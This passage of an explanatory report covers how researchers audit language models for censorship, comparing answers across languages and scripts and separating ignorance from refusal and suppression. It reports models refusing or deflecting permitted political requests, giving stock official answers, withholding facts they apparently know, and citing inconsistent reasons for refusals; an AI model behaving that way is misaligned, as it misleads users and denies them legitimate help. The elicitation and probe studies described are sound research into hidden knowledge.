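Most of the researchers' own questions asked for a judgment, such as whether a leader was a dictator or whether a country's courts were fair. A model that can state every fact about a massacre can still give a favorable answer to such a question. The studies therefore measured the tone of the answers and did not test whether a model lacked information about any particular event.

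### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that each have at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

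In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favorable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, and some other results were slightly less favorable to the government in the local language. The relationship generally held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

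A model that writes poor Turkmen might produce bland, uncritical answers in Turkmen on any subject. To check for this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. Answers about the United States were not more favorable in the languages of countries with less press freedom, which is evidence against a general effect of weak language skills. Answers about China were somewhat more favorable in those languages, possibly because those countries' media cover China favorably, though the study did not test this.

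### Repeating the audits on newer models

The models in these audits are now old, so the researchers repeated several of the studies for a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favorable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* also finds the link with press freedom in newer models.

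The new audits drop any question that a model refused in either language, while the original study let the judges score refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in the language comparison, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. The results for these two models therefore cover only the questions they answered in both languages, which may be the less sensitive ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a small gap between languages does not mean a small slant. Its Chinese answer about China won only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by placing every combination of model and language on one scale, using the Bradley–Terry model. Each combination i gets a strength s, and the odds that its answer beats that of combination j are:

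odds(i beats j) = sᵢ / sⱼ

On questions about China, the odds were about 40 to 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer would be more favorable than an average model's, a probability of about 98% (40/41). An auditor who compared only its answers in the two languages would have missed most of this difference.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models completed more of the official phrases. Part of the increase may be due to an instruction to continue the text without comment, which only the newer models received.

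### One language in two scripts

English and Chinese differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in how much censorship their writers face, so differences between a model's English and Chinese answers may not be due to censorship alone. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while those in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but computers encode many of the characters differently, so the model receives different input.

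The researchers use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training on text that has survived state censorship, including self-censorship. A model with this bias would be less likely to express views that censors prohibit. To check that such text was available to developers, the researchers searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. Developers who use Common Crawl therefore have to filter out such sites to avoid training on them, but the search doesn't show how much of any model's training data came from them.

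Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The subjects were 582 keywords from lists that Chinese platforms had used for censorship, 500 names from a US database of Chinese political prisoners, 65 political, religious and American topics that the researchers chose by hand, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. The researchers asked seven models each question ten times in each script. They also asked in English and told the models to answer in one script or the other, to separate the effect of the question's script from that of the answer's.

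In one published pair of ChatGPT answers about Tiananmen Square, the answer in Simplified Chinese mentions the student protests of 1989 but no killings. The answer in Traditional Chinese says that the authorities used troops against the demonstrators and caused many casualties. ChatGPT had therefore learned about the violence, so a complete absence of the subject from its training data cannot explain the omission in the Simplified answer. But a single pair is weak evidence of a difference between scripts, because a model's answer can also change when someone repeats the question in the same script.

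### How the researchers measured censorship bias

For a more systematic test, Ahmed and colleagues compared the answers in four ways. They counted refusals. They measured how opinionated each answer was by adding its positive and negative scores from a sentiment model. They trained word embeddings on the answers and measured how closely the subjects were associated with 70 positive and 70 negative adjectives. Finally, they built a text classifier, CensorshipDetector, to estimate whether an answer resembled censored writing.

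The classifier learned to distinguish 587,819 articles in Baidu Baike from articles in Chinese Wikipedia, the two encyclopedias that Yang and Roberts compared. It was 99.98% accurate on articles it had not trained on. News articles were a harder test, and its overall accuracy on them was 91%. It correctly labeled 93% of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored.

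The researchers take this accuracy as a sign that the classifier detects censorship, not just differences in style between the encyclopedias. The news test does not establish this, because state media and the *New York Times* also differ in style, choice of subjects and political outlook. A stronger test would use articles on the same subject from the same outlet, before and after censors edited them.

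The classifier could also have recognized whether an answer's vocabulary came from Taiwan or mainland China. The researchers converted every Traditional answer into Simplified characters before classifying it, but this did not change the words, and people in the two places use different words for many ordinary things.

### Mixed results

The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant difference on each measure. "Sensitive" combines the censored keywords, the prisoners and the hand-picked subjects.

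| Difference between scripts | Chinese prompts, sensitive | Chinese prompts, nouns | English prompts, sensitive | English prompts, nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates differ in either direction | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Simplified answers are less opinionated | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| More Simplified answers are classified as censored | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Embeddings of Simplified answers are less opinionated | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

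Each of the seven models had a significant result on at least three of the eight tests for sensitive subjects, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that all showed evidence of censorship bias. Across the models, 32 of 56 tests on sensitive subjects were significant, but so were 21 of 56 tests on ordinary nouns, where chance alone would produce only about three. The two scripts therefore led to different answers even where censorship was not an issue. The difference between sensitive subjects and nouns may also be smaller than these totals suggest, because the tests used more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, which made small differences between scripts easier to detect for the sensitive subjects.

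Refusals showed the clearest contrast between sensitive subjects and nouns. Unexpectedly, the seven models refused Chinese prompts more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850). Gemini 1.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference, with 4,392 refusals in Traditional and 2,665 in Simplified. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified.

The researchers treated a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but mainland censorship does not easily explain extra refusals in Traditional characters. Sexual keywords also drew more refusals than any other category, which suggests many refusals came from ordinary safety training.

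The classifier's results for the two Claude models also went against the prediction. It labeled almost none of their answers in Simplified Chinese as censored, but a substantial share of those in Traditional Chinese. The researchers tested only for a difference in the expected direction, so their summary reports no evidence of bias for these models and doesn't show that the pattern was reversed.

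The reported difference in Llama 3.2's refusals between Traditional and Simplified characters may have a technical cause. When asked in English to answer in Traditional characters, the model failed to reply in Chinese characters 975 times, compared with 22 times for Simplified. Many of those replies were Chinese written in Latin letters. Refusal counts for English prompts were almost equal, at 178 and 161, yet the difference was reported as extremely significant. The analysis may have counted some of the failed replies as refusals.

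### Flooding and deletion

Suppose the Chinese text about a political leader consists of 100 favorable pages and 100 critical ones. A government can change the balance by flooding the web with praise or by deleting criticism. In this invented example, both have the same effect on the share of favorable pages:

| Government action | Favorable pages | Critical pages | Share favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
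| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Adds 300 favorable pages | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Deletes 75 critical pages | 100 | 25 | 80% |

If a model's tone follows the balance of its training text, its answers about the leader will be equally favorable in the last two cases, flooding and deletion. Finding that a model is more favorable in Chinese would then barely help an auditor tell the two apart, because the likelihood ratio between them would be about 1. Only deletion produces an omission, and only if it is nearly complete.

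Waight and colleagues recognize that the Chinese state both spreads official text and removes criticism. But in their experiment with Llama 2, they only added official text, and they did not train any model on a corpus with criticism removed. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, emphasizes deletion more. It suggests that countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam produce training data with less criticism of the regime. That is plausible, but the studies do not isolate the effect of deletion.

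The version of Llama 2 trained on CulturaX documents comes closest to a test of deletion. The researchers had excluded documents that matched their collection of official text, but the model's answers still became more favorable. Missing criticism could explain this, but so could official text that their collection lacked, or the views of ordinary writers. Training another version on Chinese text from Taiwan, matched by topic and length, would have helped show whether any additional Chinese text has this effect.

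The cross-national study also has trouble separating deletion from flooding. As a check, Waight and colleagues replaced the press freedom index with separate measures from V-Dem, a research dataset on political systems. One measures how often a government blocks political information online, which is a form of deletion, and another measures how far the media can deliver a single political doctrine, which is closer to flooding. Both were associated with more favorable answers in the local language. Governments that do one often do the other, so separating their effects would require enough countries where the two measures differ, and there may be few among the 37 studied.

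A model's answers can also differ between languages when nobody has deleted anything. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues asked models about vaccination schedules, which vary from country to country. Their results suggest that health authorities' published advice influences a model's answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

The sentiment scores from Ahmed and colleagues don't clearly favor deletion over flooding. With Chinese prompts, six of the seven models were less opinionated in Simplified characters, though the difference was significant for only four. This fits deletion, because removing controversial views should make answers more neutral, while praise should make them more opinionated. But official writing can also be dry and factual, so a large amount of it could make answers more neutral too. Six of the seven models were also more positive about pro-government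 subjects in Simplified, as we would expect from flooding.

### Other reasons for different answers

People may write more warmly about their own country without state pressure. This alone cannot explain the pattern across 37 countries, because answers in the local language were not generally more favorable where the press was free. But countries with less press freedom also differ from the others in wealth, history and nationalism. The comparison of scripts has a similar weakness, because people in Taiwan would probably describe the Communist Party differently from people in mainland China even if neither government censored anything. Ordinary nouns are a poor control for this because few people have strong political feelings about them.

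Translation can change the tone of questions and answers. Waight and colleagues had judges compare each pair in both languages, which should cancel some of this effect. Using two scripts avoids most translation problems, but Ahmed and colleagues still relied on Google Translate to prepare many of their subjects. A mistranslated keyword could make a model describe the wrong thing in one script.

Post-training can also vary by language. If most of the examples that teach a model to discuss politics carefully are in English, the model may be more cautious in English than in Chinese. Providers may also apply different guardrails in different languages. In a study cited by Ahmed and colleagues, Urman and Makhortykh asked chatbots about Russian politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's chatbot followed known Russian information controls more closely when the question was in Russian.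 An auditor who saw only the chatbot's answers could mistake the effect of a guardrail for a gap in the Russian training data.

Models carry over some of what they learn in one language to others, which makes some differences between their answers smaller. The Llama 2 experiment shows that training on Simplified Chinese strongly affects answers in Traditional Chinese, so the two scripts are not independent sources of evidence. Uncensored Traditional text could similarly fill gaps in a model's Simplified answers. Finding no difference between scripts would therefore be weak evidence that the Simplified training text was complete.

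Transfer is less reliable between more distant languages, such as English and Persian in the experiment by Oji and colleagues. A larger model may transfer more, which would hide a gap in the censored language. Waight and colleagues also note that companies could remove the differences by translating questions without users seeing it or by extensive further training. The official text would still be in the corpus, but this method would no longer detect its influence.

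### A comparison that could separate flooding from deletion

The cleanest test would be to train small models on edited copies of the same corpus. A researcher could start with Chinese text from places with little political censorship and make four versions: one unchanged, one with official articles added, one with critical accounts removed, and one with both changes. Two more versions, one with unrelated text added and one with random text removed, would serve as controls, as in the Persian experiment.

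The researcher would then ask each model for facts as well as opinions. Flooding leaves the critical accounts in place, so the model can still learn a victim's name or the location of a shooting from them, while deletion removes the sources of those facts. The table shows how each would probably change a model's answers in the affected language.

| Text in that language | Opinions of the government | Facts found mainly in critical accounts | Common wrong answers |
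|---|---|---|---|
| Official text added | More favorable | The model can often complete a passage that states them | Repeat the official account |
| Critical text deleted | More favorable | The model usually fails | Follow no common account |
| Both | More favorable | The model usually fails | Repeat the official account |
| Writers are more patriotic, with no state action | More favorable | About as accurate as for uncontested events | Follow no common account |

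These predictions are less distinct in practice, because a large amount of official text could lead a model to give the official answer even if it had also learned the true one. Having the model complete a passage from a critical account should reduce this problem, because the passage points toward the critical version.

An auditor of a finished model can ask the same kinds of questions, but needs many of them unless the deletion was nearly complete. BLOOM-176B's accuracy on trivia rose by roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. At that rate, deleting 75 of 100 pages about each event would lower accuracy from about 35% to 29%. An auditor would need about 950 questions about censored events, and as many about similar uncensored ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. If only one page in 100 survived, accuracy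 would fall to about 15%, and about 70 questions of each kind would be enough.

The auditor should repeat both sets of questions in English. In another invented example, a model completes 30% of Chinese passages about censored events and 60% of those about uncensored events that received similar coverage in Taiwan. In English, it completes 50% and 55%. The gap is 30 percentage points in Chinese and 5 in English. Weak Chinese skills would lower both Chinese scores, so they could not easily explain the larger gap in Chinese.

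The details also have to be hard to learn from English, or the model might answer correctly in Chinese even though the Chinese accounts were missing. Details that newspapers in Taiwan or Hong Kong reported, but few English sources repeated, would make the best questions. Even a clear shortfall could come from post-training that makes the model avoid these events in Chinese. If the developer has released the base model, the auditor can repeat the test on it to check whether the shortfall was there before post-training.

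Thiaroye is a poor candidate for any of these comparisons. French is the official language of both France and Senegal, so the French government's figures and many of the Senegalese challenges to them are in the same language. Wolof, which most people in Senegal speak, has so little text online that a model could answer poorly in it without any censorship. There are also fewer accounts in English than in French, so a difference between a model's answers in those languages might reflect only the amount of text in each. Still, if a model gives the higher death tolls and names the historians who proposed them in French but not in English, the auditor can rule out that this information was missing from the corpus.

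## Telling ignorance from refusal and suppression

The matched-control audit of Thiaroye works only if the developer had no reason to steer the model away from the subject. Otherwise, the model could fail every question either because it never learned the facts or because they were suppressed. Most studies of this problem use Chinese models because China's Interim Measures give developers a known reason to avoid certain subjects.

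### Counting explicit refusals

Explicit refusals are the easiest failure to count because their wording usually identifies them. An auditor can also rule out ignorance as the cause of a refusal by setting a task that requires no knowledge of the subject. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* with AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. They asked each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, including 20 topics that Chinese censors heavily restrict.

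| Model | Refusals, all pages | Refusals, topics sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek refused to copy sensitive pages about equally often in Chinese and English. This suggests a developer policy, since the amount of training text in each language would not matter for copying.

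Counting refusals required some judgment. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. One of these was for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although the model had repeated longer pages more than 380 times. The program recognized refusals by set phrases, and the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for GPT-5.

Repeated monitoring can also show when a model's behavior changes. GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025. The data it had already trained on could not have changed in those two weeks, so a real jump would have to come from later training or a guardrail. But the rise may have been chance, because each topic had only about ten pages and the model's refusals were partly random. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements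 75 times out of 100, though it had not refused that page in the regular test. Weekly monitoring would cost roughly $11,000 to $14,000 a year in fees, and they estimate that repeating the tests enough to measure the randomness could multiply the cost by 100.

### Replies that avoid the question

AI Watchman's count leaves out replies that neither refuse nor comply. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, for example, it produced a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

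Some models avoid questions mostly by giving stock answers and seldom refuse outright. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 avoided answering, after removing any that at least one of three American models treated as unsafe. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of them and gave stock answers that were positive about China to the other 97.3%. An auditor who counted only refusals would have found about 270 of the 10,030 cases.

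R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering when it avoided these prompts. Ignorance alone would not explain this, since a model can reason about a question it cannot answer. However, the researchers used the missing reasoning to identify avoidance, so they could have missed cases in which R1 reasoned first and then evaded the question.

Chinese approval rules may encourage stock answers. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, describes a test of 2,000 questions that a provider must submit. The model must either refuse or stay within official limits on at least 90% of them, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A model that gives the official answer to any doubtful question meets the 90% requirement without risking too many wrongful refusals.

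Frank (2026) found in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to 0% over three generations of one model family, while the answers moved closer to the Chinese Communist Party's account. Someone who tracked only refusals would have concluded that the censorship had ended.

Evasion is harder to count because somebody has to decide what a full answer would have contained. Frank found that three AI judges labeled answers as politically evasive two to three times as often as a human rater did on the same 96 answers. Sample size also affected the results. A first screen with eight prompts per condition suggested that many models treated questions about the Party differently from matched questions about other countries, but with 32 prompts the difference remained in only a few Chinese models.

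Changing the setting of a request can help distinguish refusal from ignorance. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. A model that can write a political appeal for an invented country has the necessary skill, so its refusal to write one for China is unlikely to come from ignorance. The form of avoidance also depended on the language, with more deflection in Chinese, so a model that refuses less often in Chinese than in English could still be avoiding as many requests.

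### Hard and soft censorship

Noels and colleagues measured both open refusals, which they call "hard censorship", and the omission of details that most other models mention, which they call "soft censorship". They analyzed 156,486 replies from 14 American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. They prompted each model in each of the six official UN languages it supported.

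Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals. The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. The Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more often when asked about people born in China than about others. A shortage of training text would probably produce the opposite pattern, because a Russian developer's corpus should contain plenty of Russian text about Russian politicians.

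Some of the refusals may have been honest statements of ignorance. When the researchers asked the French model Mistral about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci, it replied that it relied on training data up to 2023. The AI evaluator counted this as a refusal. Noels and colleagues suggest that admitting ignorance could reflect extra caution about certain people, since the model could have invented an answer instead. That is possible, but it means the same reply could be evidence of either ignorance or caution.

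The test for soft censorship covered only details that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such details. This result rests on few cases, since the models agreed on an accusation of a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, which left less room for any detail. A model that never learned about an accusation would also omit it.

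The evaluator also marked 8.8% of the replies as hallucinations because they described the wrong person. These were more than twice as common as refusals, but the researchers didn't count them as either kind of censorship because they thought a provider was unlikely to steer a model into inventing things.

### The same questions for Chinese and foreign models

By contrast, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, treated a completely inaccurate answer as a sign of censorship. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, normally in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions covered events censored on social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages blocked by the government.

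| Model, asked in Chinese | Refusals |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0–2.8% |

The gap in accuracy was narrower. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in that part of the study.

The refusal rates can count ignorance as unwillingness. Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching short replies for phrases such as "I cannot", but their list also included "I do not know" and "I do not have". A model that truthfully reported a gap in its knowledge would have raised its refusal rate.

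Censorship of the public Chinese web is not enough to explain the Chinese models' refusals. Decades of censorship have removed much of the Chinese text about protests, so any model might struggle with these questions in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger, and the American models answered nearly all the questions in Chinese.

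The developers' own corpora could still be missing material. If a Chinese developer had filtered a subject out of both its Chinese and its English text, its model would do badly on that subject in both languages, which would also produce a small difference between languages and a large one between developers.

Pan and Xu then looked at 30 less sensitive topics, on which the Chinese and American models differed much less. This makes general technical weakness an unlikely explanation for the refusals. The result is less informative about omission, because the researchers had confirmed that information on these 30 topics was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. Censored Chinese text covered these topics, and developers had little reason to avoid them. A model would therefore do better on them than on sensitive topics whether it had gaps in its training data or had been trained to refuse.

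Developers may well use both methods. According to an official account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and tightened its web-crawling rules, while another company, 360, improved its blocking of sensitive content. BaiChuan's changes could create omissions, and 360's could create refusals. Pan and Xu tested BaiChuan in 2023, before the campaign, and they stress that their study does not show that regulation caused the differences they found.

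### A Nobel laureate described as a Japanese scientist

In one of the inaccurate answers, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Liu was a Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison.

Either ignorance or suppression could explain this answer. If the corpus contained almost nothing about Liu, the model might have invented a biography, as models often do for obscure people. If training discouraged the true answer without supplying a replacement, the model might have produced something else instead. Pan and Xu list the answer as a fabrication but acknowledge in a note that sparse training data can also cause such errors.

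The content of the answer hardly helps distinguish ignorance from suppression. A model guessing from the name alone would more likely have made Liu Chinese, but small models make stranger mistakes. The answer also doesn't resemble an official line that post-training might have taught. An auditor who doesn't know how often ignorant and suppressed models invent foreign biographies has no good reason to move the likelihood ratio far from 1.

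An earlier DeepSeek reply to a question about Liu, in the data that Noels and colleagues used, is a little more informative. The reply was an apology for being unable to answer. If the model answers questions about equally obscure people, some part of the system probably recognized his name. But that part could be a keyword filter, which needs only a list of names and is not evidence of what the model learned.

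The auditor could ask who won the Peace Prize in 2010, repeat the question in several languages, and compare the results with those for laureates whom no government censors. Reading all 100 answers about Liu could be even more useful, because a single reply that mentioned the prize and his imprisonment would show more about the model's knowledge than 99 false ones.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these two comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek built the more recent R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. When Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had avoided, V3 gave stock answers to 12.9% and refused 0.5%. Because the two models shared their pretraining, a gap in the pretraining corpus cannot explain why R1 avoided so many more.

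The comparison somewhat favors V3, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 had failed on. But R1 also did badly on 2,880 new questions, 30 in each of 96 categories. It avoided every question in 66 categories. Its lowest avoidance rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of the late 1950s, which led to a catastrophic famine.

Very little training can produce this behavior. The same team added 30 of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then avoided 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan and began to avoid questions on other sensitive subjects. A model that avoids several events may therefore have been trained to avoid only one of them.

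In April 2026, CEIAS tested four newer Chinese models with 40 questions about each of 37 places, including Estonia and Kenya. On the ten most affected topics, material about China replaced much or all of the answer in 24% of English replies and 59% of Mandarin ones. For GLM-5, the figures were 8% in English and 62% in Mandarin. The models generally answered questions about food and geography normally, except when the questions were about Taiwan.

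The study's results depended mainly on the topic, whichever country the question named. This is evidence against ignorance as the cause, since ignorance should have produced the worst results for the countries with the least coverage. Each question was asked only once per language, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. A host could have added its own instructions, so some of the behavior may not come from the models.

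American models also avoid some political requests. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested eight American models and two from DeepSeek. In March 2026, it asked them to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. It chose five places that punish such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

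| Model | Refusals, places that allow criticism | Refusals, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Ignorance is a weak explanation here as well, because a limerick about a king requires few facts. The Board had switched off the cloud hosts' optional safety filters, so those filters did not cause the refusals. It also counted some evasions as refusals, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism. When it asked for yes-or-no opinions instead, the models declined 41% of the time for both groups of places. An audit that used only opinion questions would have found no difference in refusals between the two groups.

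The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about Xi Jinping on the ground that it did not produce material attacking specific world leaders, yet it wrote all five flyers that the Oversight Board requested about Donald Trump. The Board could not determine whether the differences came from training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions. Its results cover which requests the models refused, so they do not show whether the same models would omit facts from an account of a massacre.

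### Occasional true answers

A model that usually gives a false answer may sometimes give the true one. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used these occasional true answers as evidence of suppressed knowledge. They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models tend to censor, including the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The reference answers were more than 1,500 facts supplied by GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers kept a fact only if it appeared in at least 3 of 20 replies and a second model confirmed it.

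The researchers focused on two Qwen3 models and sampled ten answers to each question. A fact counted as known if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model met this standard for 26% of the facts, and for 73% after the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated matters.

The added training contained nothing about the censored subjects, so it could not have taught the model facts about them. Western models had written some of the training examples, so the researchers also checked whether knowledge might have leaked in from those models. A leak is unlikely, because examples the censored models wrote themselves generally worked better. Other methods, which changed the context of the question instead of the model, also drew out more facts. Two of them worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3.5 model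 with 397 billion parameters.

Some of the increase could still come from guessing. One question asked about symbols that people use to remember the Tiananmen crackdown, and the reference answers included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the "Tank Man" photograph. A model that knew only that people had died might guess candles, but it would be unlikely to guess the statue. Longer answers also give a model more chances to mention a guessable fact.

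The choice of questions limits what the study can show about omission. Casademunt and colleagues began with 960 questions, sampled five answers to each from the larger Qwen3 model, and selected from the questions with the lowest accuracy. They preferred questions that drew both true and false answers over ones that the model always refused. The test therefore favored facts that the model had already stated correctly in some answers. If the corpus had omitted an event completely, questions about it would have been less likely to draw both kinds of answer. The share of facts that the researchers recovered therefore does not indicate how much of a model's silence is generally due to suppression.

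The remaining 27% of facts are as ambiguous as before. The smaller model may never have learned them, may still have been withholding them, or may have left them out of all ten answers by chance.

Frank's results are similarly ambiguous, even with access to the models' internals. Weakening an internal signal associated with politically sensitive subjects led three of four models to give accurate answers. The fourth substituted the wrong historical events in 72% of its replies. Frank attributes this to the model having stored its factual knowledge and its censorship together, so that removing the censorship damaged the knowledge. But a model that had learned the events poorly might also have named the wrong ones once it stopped avoiding the question.

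### Can a model recognize its own false answers?

Lie detection looks for signs that a model has information contradicting its false answer. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own earlier answers, as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The censored models judged the answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects.

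The researchers also asked the models directly whether their last response had contained inaccurate or biased statements, but this was less reliable than the first test. The larger model gave more false alarms, and the smaller one answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on statements about unrelated subjects. For the smaller model, the probes distinguished true from false answers nearly as well as asking the model did, but they did worse for the larger one. All these tests left out answers on which the measures of accuracy conflicted, so they covered only the clearer cases. Answers that mix true statements with evasions would be harder to classify.

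A model that rejects its own false answer may know the truth, or it may be reacting to the answer's style. A paragraph of official slogans looks unreliable even to a reader who knows nothing about the event. The auditor can control for style by writing two answers in the same neutral tone that differ in only one detail, such as the place where a dissident died, and asking the model which is correct. Over many pairs, a model that has not learned the details should do no better than guessing.

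Frank's results show why a successful probe may be measuring something less specific than truth. A probe separated politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones perfectly in all nine models, but in one of them it separated food from technology just as well, and even groups that Frank had assigned at random. This was possible because there were only 48 questions and thousands of internal numbers with which to tell them apart. In a stricter test on subjects that the probe had not trained on, the best results for eight models ranged from 94% to 100%. That is good evidence that the models represent political sensitivity, but not that they contain information about what happened at Tiananmen, because the wording of a question can reveal that its subject is sensitive.

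When a detector finds nothing, the result is ambiguous. The model may be ignorant, in which case it could write a false biography of Liu Xiaobo and then judge it accurate. But the detector may also have missed real suppression, because a reply that changes the subject may contain no false statement to detect.

### One true answer against many failures

Asking more questions does not solve the problem of suppression. Suppose that an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to know a fact or to be ignorant of it. If it knows the fact, there is a probability s that suppression is complete and the model never states it. Otherwise, it states the fact in one answer out of five. If an ignorant model always fails, then after n failures in a row:

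odds(ignorant) = 1 / (s + (1 − s) × 0.8ⁿ)

The table compares a model whose developer had no reason to suppress the fact (s = 0) with one that, if it learned the fact, has a 50% chance of suppressing it completely (s = 0.5).

| Failures in a row | Probability of ignorance, s = 0 | Probability of ignorance, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 53% |
| 5 | 75% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 66% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% |

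In the last column, even a million failures would leave the probability of ignorance at 67%, because a completely suppressed model fails as reliably as an ignorant one. The auditor can raise it above 67% only with evidence that makes complete suppression less likely, such as the same failures in the base model before post-training. Even then, ignorance alone would not prove that the training data omitted the material.

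A correct answer is much stronger evidence. If an ignorant model would guess a particular detail once in 1,000 answers, a single correct answer lowers the probability of ignorance from 50% to about 1%, even with s at 0.5. This applies only if the model had no web search or document to draw on.

One correct answer among many failures doesn't prove suppression, because poor recall can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model correctly names a victim of the Thiaroye shooting in 3 answers out of 100. The auditor can conclude that its training included the name at some stage, though perhaps only in post-training. To show that the model suppressed the name in the other 97 answers, the auditor would need matched control events that the model recalls much more often. Even if all 100 answers had failed, the auditor could not conclude that the model had never learned the name.

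## Filling an omission compared with removing a refusal

Who can get a model to answer questions about an event depends largely on why it doesn't answer them. A developer who trained the model to refuse can reverse that decision, and the model may already have learned the facts. If the training corpus omitted the event, someone has to find accounts of it, get permission to use them, and either train the model on them or include them in the prompt. The omission can't be filled if no account survives.

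| Remedy | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add sources and retrain | Digital accounts, preferably many | A full training run | Facts on too few pages for the model to learn |
| Pretrain further | The same accounts, usually with many rewritten versions | Hours or days of computing for a small model | Errors in the accounts, which rewriting multiplies |
| Fine-tune on new facts | Questions with settled answers | Damage to facts the model already had | Context, and disputes over the answers |
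| Edit single facts | Access to the weights or a store of corrections | Checking each edit for side effects | Everything connected to the fact |
| Search for documents | Accounts that the search tool can find | A search for each question | The gap in the model itself |
| Remove a refusal | The developer's agreement, or open weights | A modest amount of post-training | Any facts the corpus lacked |

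### How lasting a gap is

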